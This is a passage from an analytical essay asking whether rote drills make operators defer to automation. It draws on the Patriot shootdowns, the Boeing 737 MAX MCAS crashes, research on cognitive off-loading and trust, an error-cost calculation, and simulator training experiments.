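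In the 1980s the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expertise. People with routine expertise handle familiar cases quickly and accurately, while people with adaptive expertise can also handle cases that no learned procedure fits. A cook with routine expertise can make an excellent sauce from a recipe he has used for years. If he runs out of eggs, he may be stuck, whereas a cook who knows what the eggs do in the sauce can look for a substitute. When both have all their ingredients, nobody could tell the two cooks apart by tasting the sauce. Similarly, an army that certifies crews on familiar drills can't tell from the results which crews could handle an unfamiliar case.

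Hawley and colleagues summarise a 2001 paper on adaptive teams by Klein and Pierce, who thought that ordinary military training tended to produce inflexible crews. They blamed the habit of mastering routines instead of learning to solve problems, and called the result "experiosclerosis". Crews believe they are experts because they perform the routines well, then find that the routines constrain them in combat. Klein and Pierce also criticised training that progresses so gently that trainees avoid mistakes, because people improve their mental models partly by finding out that they were wrong. They expected most crews not to become adaptive, although they believed most were capable of it.

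Hawley and colleagues give no figures comparing drilled crews with others, so their view that rote drills make crews rigid is an informed opinion. It is also unclear whether crews become rigid because they never practise solving problems or because of the repetition itself. In the first case, adding such practice should help even if crews keep all their drills, but in the second they would have to drill less.

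Adding surprises to the training may not be enough in either case. Hawley and colleagues report Rasmussen's warning that an abnormal event can become routine once it enters the training programme. Trainees then learn to deal with that event rather than the wider class of surprises it belongs to. Hawley's team thought a scenario lost its value after about three uses with the same group, because the trainees recognised it and began to tailor their responses to it. A Patriot crew that has practised the Tornado shootdown many times may have learned only a rote response to that scenario.

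### When the cue fails

What a drill stores in memory is a link between a cue and an action. The trainee learns to perform the action well, but during practice the instructor has usually made sure that the cue is clear and that the action is correct. Outside the classroom, the link can fail in four ways:

- **The cue is missing.** A sensor breaks or the designers never provided an alarm, so nothing prompts the operator to begin.
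- **The cue is masked.** The alarm is working, but the operator does not notice it among other lights and noises.
- **The cue is ambiguous.** The same signs could call for different drills, or they only partly resemble the signs the operator learned.
- **The cue is present but the action is wrong.** The alarm is false, or something unusual about the situation makes the normal response harmful.

The Tornado shootdown belongs to the last category, because the missile symbol on the Patriot display was false. In an Air France crash in 2009, the cues were ambiguous. Ice had blocked the probes that measure the aircraft's speed, and the crew received a series of failure messages. According to the French investigators, as summarised by the NTSB, the messages did not help the crew diagnose the blockage quickly or match what they saw to the right procedure.

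An engine fire is much better suited to a drill. On a typical twin-engined airliner, heat detectors set off a bell and a red light that identifies the engine. The pilots close that engine's throttle, cut off its fuel and pull a handle that isolates it. If the light stays on, they discharge an extinguisher. The bell is hard to miss, and the light has one main meaning. Shutting down an engine after a false alarm usually does little harm, because the aircraft can fly on the other one, whereas ignoring a real fire could be fatal. The pilots therefore do not need to know why the engine is burning before they act.

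Even this drill requires some judgement. The pilots have to fly the aircraft while they deal with the fire, and check with each other that they are shutting down the correct engine. If the other engine has already failed, the normal response could leave them with no power. The drill works well because such exceptions are rare and the designers have made the cue reliable, so its success depends as much on the aircraft as on the pilots' training.

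### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on a memorised response in the 737 MAX too, but the cues for it were much worse. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

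MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the false reading continued, MCAS would act again five seconds after they released the switches.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the omission. Boeing reasoned that pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves without a command, known as a runaway stabiliser. In that procedure, they hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, flip two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor, and then adjust the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow their memorised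 procedures.

On 28 October 2018, MCAS activated because of a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. The captain compared the instruments, worked out that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer, who soon found the control column too heavy to hold back. The captain then treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser and flipped the cut-out switches, which turned off the stabiliser's motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, which confirmed that he had found its source, whether or not he meant this as a test. He switched the motor off again and the crew landed safely. Boeing had assumed that a crew would respond within about three seconds, but KNKT calculated that this crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, during which MCAS activated 12 times.

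Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning, with the same fault. They countered MCAS more than 20 times but never recognised a runaway stabiliser. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct the movements enough. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The cues failed in all four ways on these two flights. The alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors was missing. It should have been on every MAX, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Another cue, the sound of a wheel beside the pilots that spins when the stabiliser moves, was probably masked. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, was running continuously, and KNKT thought its noise could have covered the sound.

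The stabiliser's movement was ambiguous. A runaway stabiliser typically moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, and the pilots could reverse each one. Another system, speed trim, also moves it in normal flight. After landing in Jakarta, the captain of the first flight reported that speed trim had been "running to the wrong direction". He had found the right remedy even though he misidentified the cause, so a pilot's mental model can be useful without being correct in every detail.

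Finally, the stick shaker cued the wrong action. Pilots learn to respond to a stall by lowering the nose, but the aircraft was not stalling, and lowering the nose just after take-off would have been dangerous. The captain of the first flight kept the nose up and the engines at take-off power. Pulling back on the column also had less effect than on earlier 737s, where it interrupted any electric command that was pushing the nose down. Boeing had designed the newer aircraft to disable this function while MCAS was operating.

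Boeing had not tested pilots against this combination of cues. In its simulator trials, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but left out the false speed readings and the stick shaker that a faulty sensor would also cause, so the trials showed how pilots responded to a fairly clear cue. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses, and KNKT called Boeing's reliance on memory items "inappropriate". KNKT also noted that pilots did not practise the runaway stabiliser procedure again in their transition training for the MAX.

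The second Lion Air flight also supports the case for drills. The captain told the first officer to perform the memory items for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not. He found the checklist only after about four minutes, although it was listed on the second line of the index on the handbook's cover. The official list of contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, includes weaknesses in manual flying and checklist use that had already appeared during training.

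More drilling might have given this crew more time, but it would not necessarily have given them the solution. The crew on the previous flight had performed the same memory items and MCAS had kept activating, so someone still had to realise that a different procedure was needed.

But good judgement in one decision does not guarantee it in the next. The captain who solved the stabiliser problem then flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still running, for about an hour and a half in all. He explained that none of the three checklists he had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 27 flights on which a 737's stick shaker activated during or shortly after take-off, and only five crews, including his, continued to their destination. The airline's handbook stated that checklists could not cover every situation and that the captain had to use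 good judgement.

### The second crash and the recommendations

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision that described the effects of a faulty angle sensor and emphasised that pilots should flip the cut-out switches and leave them there. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew encountered the fault shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa. They discussed the switches and, according to the flight data, apparently used them. But the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and KNKT, citing the preliminary Ethiopian report, writes that the crew found manual adjustment did not work. The data suggest that they later turned the electric motor back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

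This crew seems to have recognised the cue and taken the main drilled action, so recognition alone does not explain their failure. By then the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the next step in the procedure did not have the expected effect. Investigators still disagree about how much the pilots could have done. The Ethiopian government's final report blamed Boeing alone and described the dive as "unrecoverable". French and US investigators sharply criticised that report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

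In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure when assuming that pilots would respond correctly, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also wanted better methods for testing such assumptions, and cockpit systems that would show pilots which action was most urgent.

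Most of these recommendations would improve the cues or the way manufacturers test them. They suggest that a manufacturer should not count a memorised procedure as a safeguard until it has checked that pilots can recognise when to use it. They do not show that the pilots' training was adequate, because the NTSB was examining how the FAA and Boeing had certified the aircraft.

### Foundation or rival?

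Hawley and colleagues wanted Patriot crews to acquire adaptive expertise, but they thought it had to build on solid routine expertise. Frank and Kluge's account of problem solving helps explain why. A person facing a new problem recalls a skill that worked in a similar situation, compares the two situations and adapts the skill to fit, so someone who has learned no procedures has little to adapt.

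The captain on the flight from Denpasar saw movements that did not look like a typical runaway stabiliser, but they were similar enough for him to try the procedure for one. He needed judgement to select it, and he also needed to have learned it.

Drills and judgement can still compete for time. On a short course, a Patriot operator who spends an hour drilling a fixed sequence has one less hour to practise on ambiguous tracks. They may also compete during an emergency, since an operator who responds automatically has less opportunity for doubt. Hawley and colleagues thought the Army made this worse by encouraging the attitude that "This is the way we do it, and any other way is wrong."

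Hawley's team wanted crews to learn even the basics of air battle operations from scenarios rather than drills. On this view, judgement depends on routine expertise. Rote drill is one way to acquire that expertise, and it works best for tasks whose steps and cues stay the same.

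## Cognitive off-loading and the argument that drills encourage it

An operator who lacks judgement might let the computer decide, override it for no good reason, or do nothing. Critics who think that rote drills make crews defer to their machines therefore have to explain why a poorly prepared operator would tend to defer. In their comparison of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita explained it by cognitive off-loading.

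### What people off-load and why

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines off-loading as using physical action to make a task less mentally demanding, such as tilting your head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for relying on any support that reduces the mental work a person would otherwise do, such as a calculator or a satellite navigation system. The broader sense suits operators better, because a Patriot operator who accepts the computer's identification of a track performs hardly any physical action but leaves the work of identifying it to the computer.

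Much of the research concerns memory. Gilbert's *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) presents a simple model of the choice between remembering something and setting a reminder. Whatever a person holds in memory takes up limited room that he could use for something else. A reminder takes a little effort to set, but he can have practically any number of them. He weighs the memory space and the effort against the value of remembering. He may remember a single errand but write a list when he has six. An operator with 50 tracks on his screen likewise cannot think hard about all of them at once. If the computer sorts them, he can concentrate on the few that look odd.

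But a computer's identification, unlike a shopping list, is a conclusion the operator did not reach himself. He can check it only by doing some of the work he wanted to avoid, whereas the writer of a list knows how far to believe it because he wrote everything on it. Risko told Time (2026) that off-loading to AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours", such as analysing information and making decisions, though air-defence crews had been off-loading decisions of this kind for decades.

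Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "off-loading" only for deliberately handing over a distinct task, as when someone uses a calculator. They use "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and let many of them consult a chatbot that they had secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when their answers were wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

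The 15-point loss means that people accepted wrong answers to problems they could often have solved alone. These were commission errors, much like those of Skitka's students, and nobody had drilled the participants. People can off-load their judgement without drills, so the critics have to show that drills make off-loading more likely.

### Off-loading and its neighbours

Writers on military AI often treat off-loading and automation bias as the same thing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for instance, describes people with automation bias as showing cognitive off-loading. The two usually occur together, but each can occur alone. The same is true of complacency, deskilling and authorised delegation (an organisation's decision to give a task to a machine).

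Suppose a control-room operator sets an alarm to remind him to read a tank level in twenty minutes. When it rings, he reads the level himself and thinks about what it means. He has off-loaded only the remembering, so this is off-loading without bias or complacency.

A radiologist might study a scan, find no fracture, and then change her report without looking again when a program marks one. This is automation bias, because she has let the program's output replace her own weighing of the evidence, but it involves hardly any off-loading, since she had already read the scan herself.

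A ship's officer using autopilot may know that he should check the ship's position against landmarks every 15 minutes, but do it only once during his watch. If the autopilot drifts often enough to justify checking that frequently, he is complacent. He has not off-loaded the checking, because the autopilot only steers and nothing else checks the position for him.

Lauren Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) gives a good example of authorised delegation. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. Kahn presents this as part of the normal history of off-loading. However,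 the pilot is following an instruction that the Navy has good reason to give, not choosing to save himself effort, so his reliance on the computer does not show bias.

Deskilling is easiest to see when people work without the machine. Cash and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera. After their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, these doctors found growths in fewer patients when working without AI than they had before the tool was introduced. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, it is deskilling rather than bias or off-loading, because the doctors had no tool to defer to during those examinations.

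These distinctions affect how we interpret the Patriot shootdowns. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if standard procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, not a biased operator. To the extent that Patriot crews trusted the system because the Army had taught them to, they were delegating as authorised, so their deference is poor evidence that drills had weakened their judgement.

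### Trust and self-confidence

Whether an operator hands a decision to a machine depends partly on how much he trusts it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, described trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person achieve his goals when the outcome is uncertain and he has something to lose. Researchers have sometimes measured trust by counting how often people use a machine. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and use, and found only a weak correlation between them. A driver may trust his navigation system and still ignore it in his own neighbourhood because he knows the streets better.

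In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray found that people's use of automation depends on the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. An operator who rates his trust in an automatic controller at 7 out of 10 and his ability to run the plant by hand at 5 will probably leave the controller on. If he rates his ability at 9, he will probably take over, even though he trusts the controller just as much.

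Patton tested this with about 150 students. On one side of a screen, a truck slowly filled with parcels, and the student had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other side, the student matched parcel codes. An automated aid could flash a message when the truck was full, and it was right in 13 of 15 trials. After trying the task with and without the aid, the students chose whether to have it in the next round. They later repeated these steps at another level of difficulty.

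Students who turned the aid down both times had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the aid. The gap was smaller among those who chose it once, and smallest among those who chose it both times. Across the whole group, self-confidence exceeded trust by about one point on a ten-point scale, yet students chose the aid more than half the time. People with a smaller gap therefore tend to choose the aid more often, but they do not switch to it exactly where trust equals self-confidence. Patton asked about trust and confidence only after the students had chosen, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices.

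Students' confidence was a poor guide to their ability. They dispatched 57 per cent of trucks on time in the harder version of the task, compared with 63 per cent in the easier version, but they felt about as confident and were no more likely to choose the aid. Patton describes earlier work with similar results, including a 1995 study by Victor Riley in which people's accuracy without automation did not correlate with how much they used it.

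In several laboratory experiments, people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, regardless of how good their memory actually was. But *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (2024) reports that people who underestimated their memory did not off-load more often when they had the option.

This suggests that operators who lack confidence are more likely to defer to the machine than operators who lack ability. An operator who has poor judgement but thinks it is good may override the machine too often.

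### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Drills leave operators with thin mental models.
2. Operators with thin mental models judge the machine's output poorly.
3. Operators who judge poorly, or who doubt themselves, defer to the machine.
4. Deferring removes the practice that would build their judgement.

If the first two premises are true, drilled operators will cope badly when the machine is wrong in an unfamiliar way. Only the third premise connects this to reliance on automation. The fourth adds a feedback loop, in which operators defer to the machine because their judgement is poor, and deferring keeps it poor.

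**Thin mental models.** A course made up mainly of drills may leave a trainee with little understanding of the system, because he can perform a drill perfectly without knowing why any of the steps work. His mental model is thin because nobody has explained the system to him, though, and an instructor can explain a system and drill a sequence in the same week. Airline pilots, for example, practise putting on oxygen masks and also learn what thin air does to the brain. Repetition can even improve a mental model if the trainee watches how the system responds each time. The premise that drills leave mental models thin is most convincing for short courses, such as the Patriot operators' course, where drills take up the hours that an instructor would need for explanation.

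Operators need their mental models to notice some wrong outputs, but many checks require very little understanding. Skitka's students could have caught every bad directive by looking at the gauges, and an instructor could easily drill a check like that. A drilled check fails when the fault also affects the check, as with the Tornado's dead IFF, and the operator then has to understand what else could explain the result.

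The third premise gives two reasons for deferring, self-doubt and poor judgement, and the evidence for self-doubt is better. Shaw and Nave found that people with lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers. But the students who did worse in Patton's harder task did not use the aid more often, apparently because they had not lost confidence.

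This is awkward for the critics, because drills tend to make people confident, as Hawley thought they did with Patriot crews. If a drill raises an operator's self-confidence and leaves his trust in the machine unchanged, Lee and Moray's finding implies that he will rely on the machine less. The critics could answer that confidence is specific to a task. A crew may be very sure that it can launch a missile quickly but much less sure that it can tell a missile from an aircraft, and so leave the identification to the computer. This is plausible, but researchers would have to ask crews about the two tasks separately to confirm it.

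Drills also free attention, which may be an even more serious problem for the critics. Suppose an operator has to start a pump while an automatic controller holds a tank's temperature. If he has drilled the starting sequence, starting the pump takes less of his attention and he is less likely to miss a controller failure, which is the opposite of what the critics predict.

The critics can reply that spare attention helps only an operator who knows what to look for. A drilled operator will see the temperature leave its normal range, but he may accept a false reading from the controller if it looks normal, however often he checks it. Drills would then reduce omission errors but not commission errors. Experimenters could test this by counting the two kinds of error separately in drilled and undrilled groups.

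Cash and colleagues consider it almost certain that people who off-load the practice of a skill will have trouble acquiring it. They describe secondary-school students who practised mathematics with an AI tool that could solve the problems for them and then did worse in a test without it than students who had never had AI. Another group used an AI tutor that questioned them instead of giving answers, and did no worse than those without AI. How people use the machine's answer therefore matters. An operator who works out why the computer identified a track as hostile, and later learns whether it was right, is practising his judgement even if he accepted the identification at the time.

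The fourth premise also applies to anyone who defers, whatever their training. It can explain why a deferential operator does not improve, but it gives no reason to expect drilled operators to be more deferential than others. The loss may also be limited to particular skills. Cash and colleagues think basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention are probably more resilient than the particular skills people off-load, so an operator who has deferred for years may still be able to learn to judge.

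Off-loading may also change the confidence on which the third premise depends. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people diagnostic decisions to make with different kinds of support. People who worked unaided judged their own performance most accurately. Those who off-loaded only their judgement became overconfident, while those who off-loaded both memory and judgement became underconfident. An underconfident operator might defer even more next time, as the critics' loop requires. It is harder to predict what an overconfident operator would do, since he may be confident only because he has the machine's help.

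### When checking does more harm than good

Deference can be the better choice for an operator who is bad at checking, as a small calculation shows, although the critics usually treat it as a mistake.

Suppose a machine makes 100 calls, such as identifying tracks as hostile or friendly, and gets 5 of them wrong. An operator who accepts everything ends up with 5 errors. An operator who checks every call catches a share *h* of the wrong ones, but he also overrides a share *f* of the right ones by mistake. The number of errors left is:

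5(1 − *h*) + 95*f*

The first part is the number of wrong calls he accepts, and the second is the number of right calls he overrides. The table compares a good checker, who catches 80 per cent of the wrong calls and overrides 2 per cent of the right ones, with a weak checker, who catches 40 per cent and overrides 5 per cent. The last column gives each wrongly accepted call five times the weight of a wrong override.

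| Operator | Wrong calls accepted | Right calls overridden | Total errors | Cost if accepting a wrong call is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Good checker (*h* = 0.8, *f* = 0.02) | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Weak checker (*h* = 0.4, *f* = 0.05) | 3 | 4.75 | 7.75 | 19.75 |

The good checker reduces the errors from 5 to 2.9. The weak checker increases them to 7.75, so he would do better to leave the machine alone. There are 19 right calls for every wrong one, so even a slight tendency to doubt right calls adds many errors. If all errors are equally bad, checking helps only when *h* is more than 19 times *f*. It is 40 times *f* for the good checker and only 8 times *f* for the weak one.

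The result changes if some errors are worse than others. If a wrongly accepted call counts five times as much as a wrong override, accepting everything gives a weighted error total of 25, and the weak checker reduces it to 19.75. He still makes more errors than the machine would alone, but fewer of the more serious kind. His checking starts to reduce the total once a wrongly accepted call counts about 2.4 times as much as a wrong override.

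In air defence, a wrong override can also be the worse error, because a crew that overrides the computer's correct identification of an incoming missile may be killed. If a wrong override is five times as bad as a wrongly accepted call, accepting every call gives a weighted error total of 5, while even the good checker's total is 10.5. This fits the Defense Science Board's view that Patriot's way of operating suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in Iraq.

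The machine's accuracy also matters. If it got only 1 call in 100 wrong, the good checker would leave about 2.2 errors per 100 calls, compared with 1 for the machine alone. As machines improve, checking looks worse when judged only by the number of errors, and the case for it depends more on how serious the remaining errors are.

Real operators do not check every call with the same care, and even a weak checker might do some good by concentrating on the calls that look strange. Operators also do not usually know their own *h* and *f*. Still, the calculation shows that deferring can be a reasonable response to poor preparation. An operator who knows that he often mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles, and that the computer seldom does, may be right to accept its identifications. In that case, whoever put him in charge of the computer without teaching him to check it is at fault.

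The same calculation suggests that warnings alone may achieve little. Suppose an instructor tells the weak checker that the machine often makes mistakes, and the checker becomes more suspicious of every call. He now catches 60 per cent of the wrong calls, but he also overrides 10 per cent of the right ones. His errors rise from 7.75 to 11.5. If accepting a wrong call is five times as bad as overriding a right one, his weighted total falls only from 19.75 to 19.5. To improve, he has to get better at telling wrong calls from right ones, so that *h* rises without *f* rising too.

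### The case for off-loading

Many writers on automation regard off-loading as normal and often desirable. Lindauer (2026), in *To Offload or Not to Offload*, argues that machines can take over tiring, low-value work and free people's attention for harder problems. A doctor whose software writes up the consultation can attend more to the patient, and soldiers whose sensors sort through possible threats have more time to decide how to respond. Lindauer argues mostly from what the technology can do and gives little evidence on how people use the freed attention. He also worries that people who constantly off-load their thinking may lose skills and become unable to explain their own decisions.

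Kahn makes a similar case from the history of aviation. Pilots of early aircraft had to work the controls continuously to keep the plane stable. Hydraulic systems and autopilots relieved them of this, and pilots now mostly supervise. She argues that keeping a person in control of every step can cause accidents, because it adds to the load on people who are already under stress. She thinks over-reliance is a real danger, but one that armed forces can manage through training, testing and rules for using their systems.

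People can also neglect automation that would help them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called this disuse and distinguished it from misuse, which is relying on automation too much. In the experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, participants identified aircraft with advice from an algorithm, and they rejected correct advice far more often than they followed incorrect advice. A trainer who worries only about deference could lead operators to reject even more correct advice.

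On this view, trainers should decide which work an operator can safely hand over, rather than try to stop operators from off-loading. Cash and colleagues describe how a student might ask an AI for the answer to a mathematics problem, for the answer and an explanation, or only for a hint about where to start, and they expect each to affect his learning differently. A Patriot operator has similar choices. He can let the computer track every aircraft in range and still check it before he fires by asking what else could have produced the symbol on his screen, a check nobody makes if he off-loads that question too.

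## How drilled operators handle unfamiliar faults

If drills leave operators with limited mental models, and such operators judge the machine's output poorly, then drilled operators should do badly on faults they have never practised. Researchers can test this without measuring how much operators rely on the machine. They train two groups in different ways for the same length of time, then give both a mixture of practised and novel faults.

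The second group is essential because nearly everyone does worse on novel faults than on practised ones. Suppose drilled trainees diagnose eight out of ten practised faults but only four out of ten novel ones, while trainees who spent the same hours on something else diagnose five and four. The drills then helped a lot with practised faults and did no harm on novel ones, although someone who saw only the drilled trainees' results might blame the drills for the drop from eight to four. The critics are right only if drilled trainees do worse on novel faults than other trainees do.

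### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised their study in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). All 18 responded correctly to each emergency when it was first presented in the form they knew from training. When the same emergencies then arose in circumstances that training does not usually include, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

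*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes how pilots handled a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less well when the emergency came as a surprise.

The pilots had already shown that they knew the right responses, so ignorance of the procedures cannot explain their errors. Geven thought that ordinary drills give pilots no practice at recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall does not have to work out that he is in one.

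However, the researchers did not compare these pilots with others who had trained differently, so their results show that the pilots' skills were narrow but not that predictable drills were the cause. Pilots who had spent the same hours on other training might have struggled just as much with the unfamiliar faults, and might have failed the familiar versions too.

Surprise is another possible explanation, as the same review points out, and so is startle. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, researchers tried to surprise pilots with events that were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain, and to startle them with events that were sudden, loud or immediately threatening. A pilot who understands stalls well may still lose several seconds when a warning startles him. If that happened to Casner's pilots, practice at recovering from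 startle would have helped them more than a better mental model.

Annemarie Landman, a researcher who tested airline pilots with an unexpected stall, told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned from scripted scenarios may be "brittle". One of her pilots said he had formed a different "mental image" of the task and had to change it quickly. Landman added that it was still not very clear how to train pilots for surprises, or whether instructors needed to surprise them in the simulator.

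### Predictable and variable practice

A Dutch experiment published in 2018 compared two kinds of training. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a model largely new to them. Each pilot made 14 short practice flights, and on every flight either an engine or the rudder failed.

When one engine fails, the other turns the aircraft and rolls it to one side. The pilot holds it straight with the rudder on the tail and the ailerons on the wings. These surfaces work by deflecting air, so they become less effective as the aircraft slows. At about 80 knots, they can no longer balance the thrust of a single engine.

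The experimenters told half the pilots in advance what would fail and how to respond, and these pilots dealt with the same failure several times in a row. The other half knew only that something would go wrong, and the experimenters explained the failure to them after the first flight of each pair. This group also faced a mix of failure types, with varied timing and other details.

In the main test, one engine gradually lost more than half its power during take-off, and later in the flight the rudder lost most of its effect. None of the pilots had practised landing with uneven thrust. To land safely, they had to foresee that they would lose control if they slowed down. They could then keep their speed up, or use little power and descend more steeply.

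Nine of the ten pilots with variable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed elsewhere and four lost control of the aircraft. Three pilots in that group added power when the ailerons stopped working, which made the imbalance worse.

This is the best experimental support for the critics, but it counts against predictable practice, not against repetition as such. Both groups made the same number of practice flights with the same types of failure, and both spent about half an hour at the controls, so extra repetition does not explain the predictable group's failure.

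The pilots also took a second test, unrelated to uneven thrust, in which the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low. The two groups did about equally well. Pilots with variable practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and those with predictable practice took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Variable practice had apparently taught pilots more about flying with uneven thrust, but had not made them better at handling surprises in general. They also rated the events in the main test as easier to understand. This supports the idea that a better mental model helped them.

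The experiment has other weaknesses besides its size. The researchers tested the pilots soon after practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasted. Half an hour of practice was also too short to make anyone proficient, whereas airline pilots repeat their drills for years. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots with relevant experience into the predictable group to balance the two. If this had any effect, it should have helped that group.

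A more serious problem is that the variable group may have practised something closer to the test. The experimenters had them speed up halfway through some of their flights, and speed was critical in the test. Three pilots in the group also lost the use of their ailerons during practice and so discovered the danger. The difference in landings remained statistically significant without those three. Still, the experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from unpredictability, the mixture of failures or this extra experience.

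Too much variety can also be a problem. In *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability*, Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022) had 76 volunteers play a computer game in which they steered a spacecraft, shot at a fortress and dismantled three types of mine, each with its own key sequence. One group practised a single type of mine in each session. Another began with separate types and gradually mixed them, and the third practised them in mixed order from the start.

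When the mines later appeared in mixed order, the players who had practised one type at a time were the slowest. They also made more errors at the first step, presumably because they had never had to choose between procedures. The players then faced a new mine whose procedure combined two of the old ones. Those who had practised in mixed order from the start made the most errors on it, and did significantly worse than those who had practised one type at a time. Both differences had disappeared a week later.

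Repetitive practice made it harder to select a procedure, but it seems to have made it easier to perform a new one built from familiar parts. This fits Frank and Kluge's view that people solve problems by adapting skills they already have, but it doesn't fit the critics' claim. However, pressing keys in a new order requires much less judgement than diagnosing a fault, and nearly a third of the people who signed up dropped out. The effects also disappeared after a week, which is a reason to be cautious about the 2018 experiment, since it had no delayed test.

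### Drills on a simulated life-support system

Several longer experiments used the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within set limits. When something breaks, the trainee has to keep the cabin stable, by hand if necessary, while finding the fault and ordering a repair.

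Different faults can look alike. The oxygen level falls whether the oxygen valve is leaking or blocked, so a trainee who looks only at that level cannot tell which repair to order. The flow rate is too low if the valve is blocked, and does not match the rate at which the oxygen tank is emptying if the valve is leaking.

In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned engineering students to one of three kinds of training on this simulator. Forty of the 48 students completed the experiment. All of them learned the same five faults in about three and a quarter hours, including breaks.

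Students in the drill group spent three minutes memorising the steps for each fault, then followed them closely in five exercises. Another group had emphasis shift training, which aims to teach people to divide their attention. These students used the whole simulation, but in each exercise the instructor gave priority to one of the two main jobs, keeping the cabin stable or finding the fault. The priority then changed so that they practised both.

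The remaining students received emphasis shift training combined with situation awareness training. The instructor stopped the simulation during an exercise and asked, for instance, what the temperature was doing, what this meant and what the student should do next. They then discussed the answers. This gave students practice in the parts of judgement that a drill can leave out.

The researchers tested everyone straight after training and again two and six weeks later. The table shows the percentage of faults that each group misdiagnosed.

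| Training | Type of fault | Straight after | Two weeks later | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | Practised | 21.5 | 51.3 | 33.3 |
| Drill | Novel | 46.2 | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| Emphasis shift | Practised | 40.0 | 59.0 | 41.0 |
| Emphasis shift | Novel | 38.5 | 51.3 | 38.5 |
| Emphasis shift and situation awareness | Practised | 50.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |
| Emphasis shift and situation awareness | Novel | 53.6 | 52.4 | 35.7 |

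Drill was clearly the best preparation for practised faults. Burkolter and colleagues concluded that the combined training helped with novel faults, but the table supports this only at six weeks. Straight after training, the combined group did worse on them than the drill group. Averaged over the three tests, the drill group misdiagnosed about 48 per cent of novel faults and the combined group about 47 per cent.

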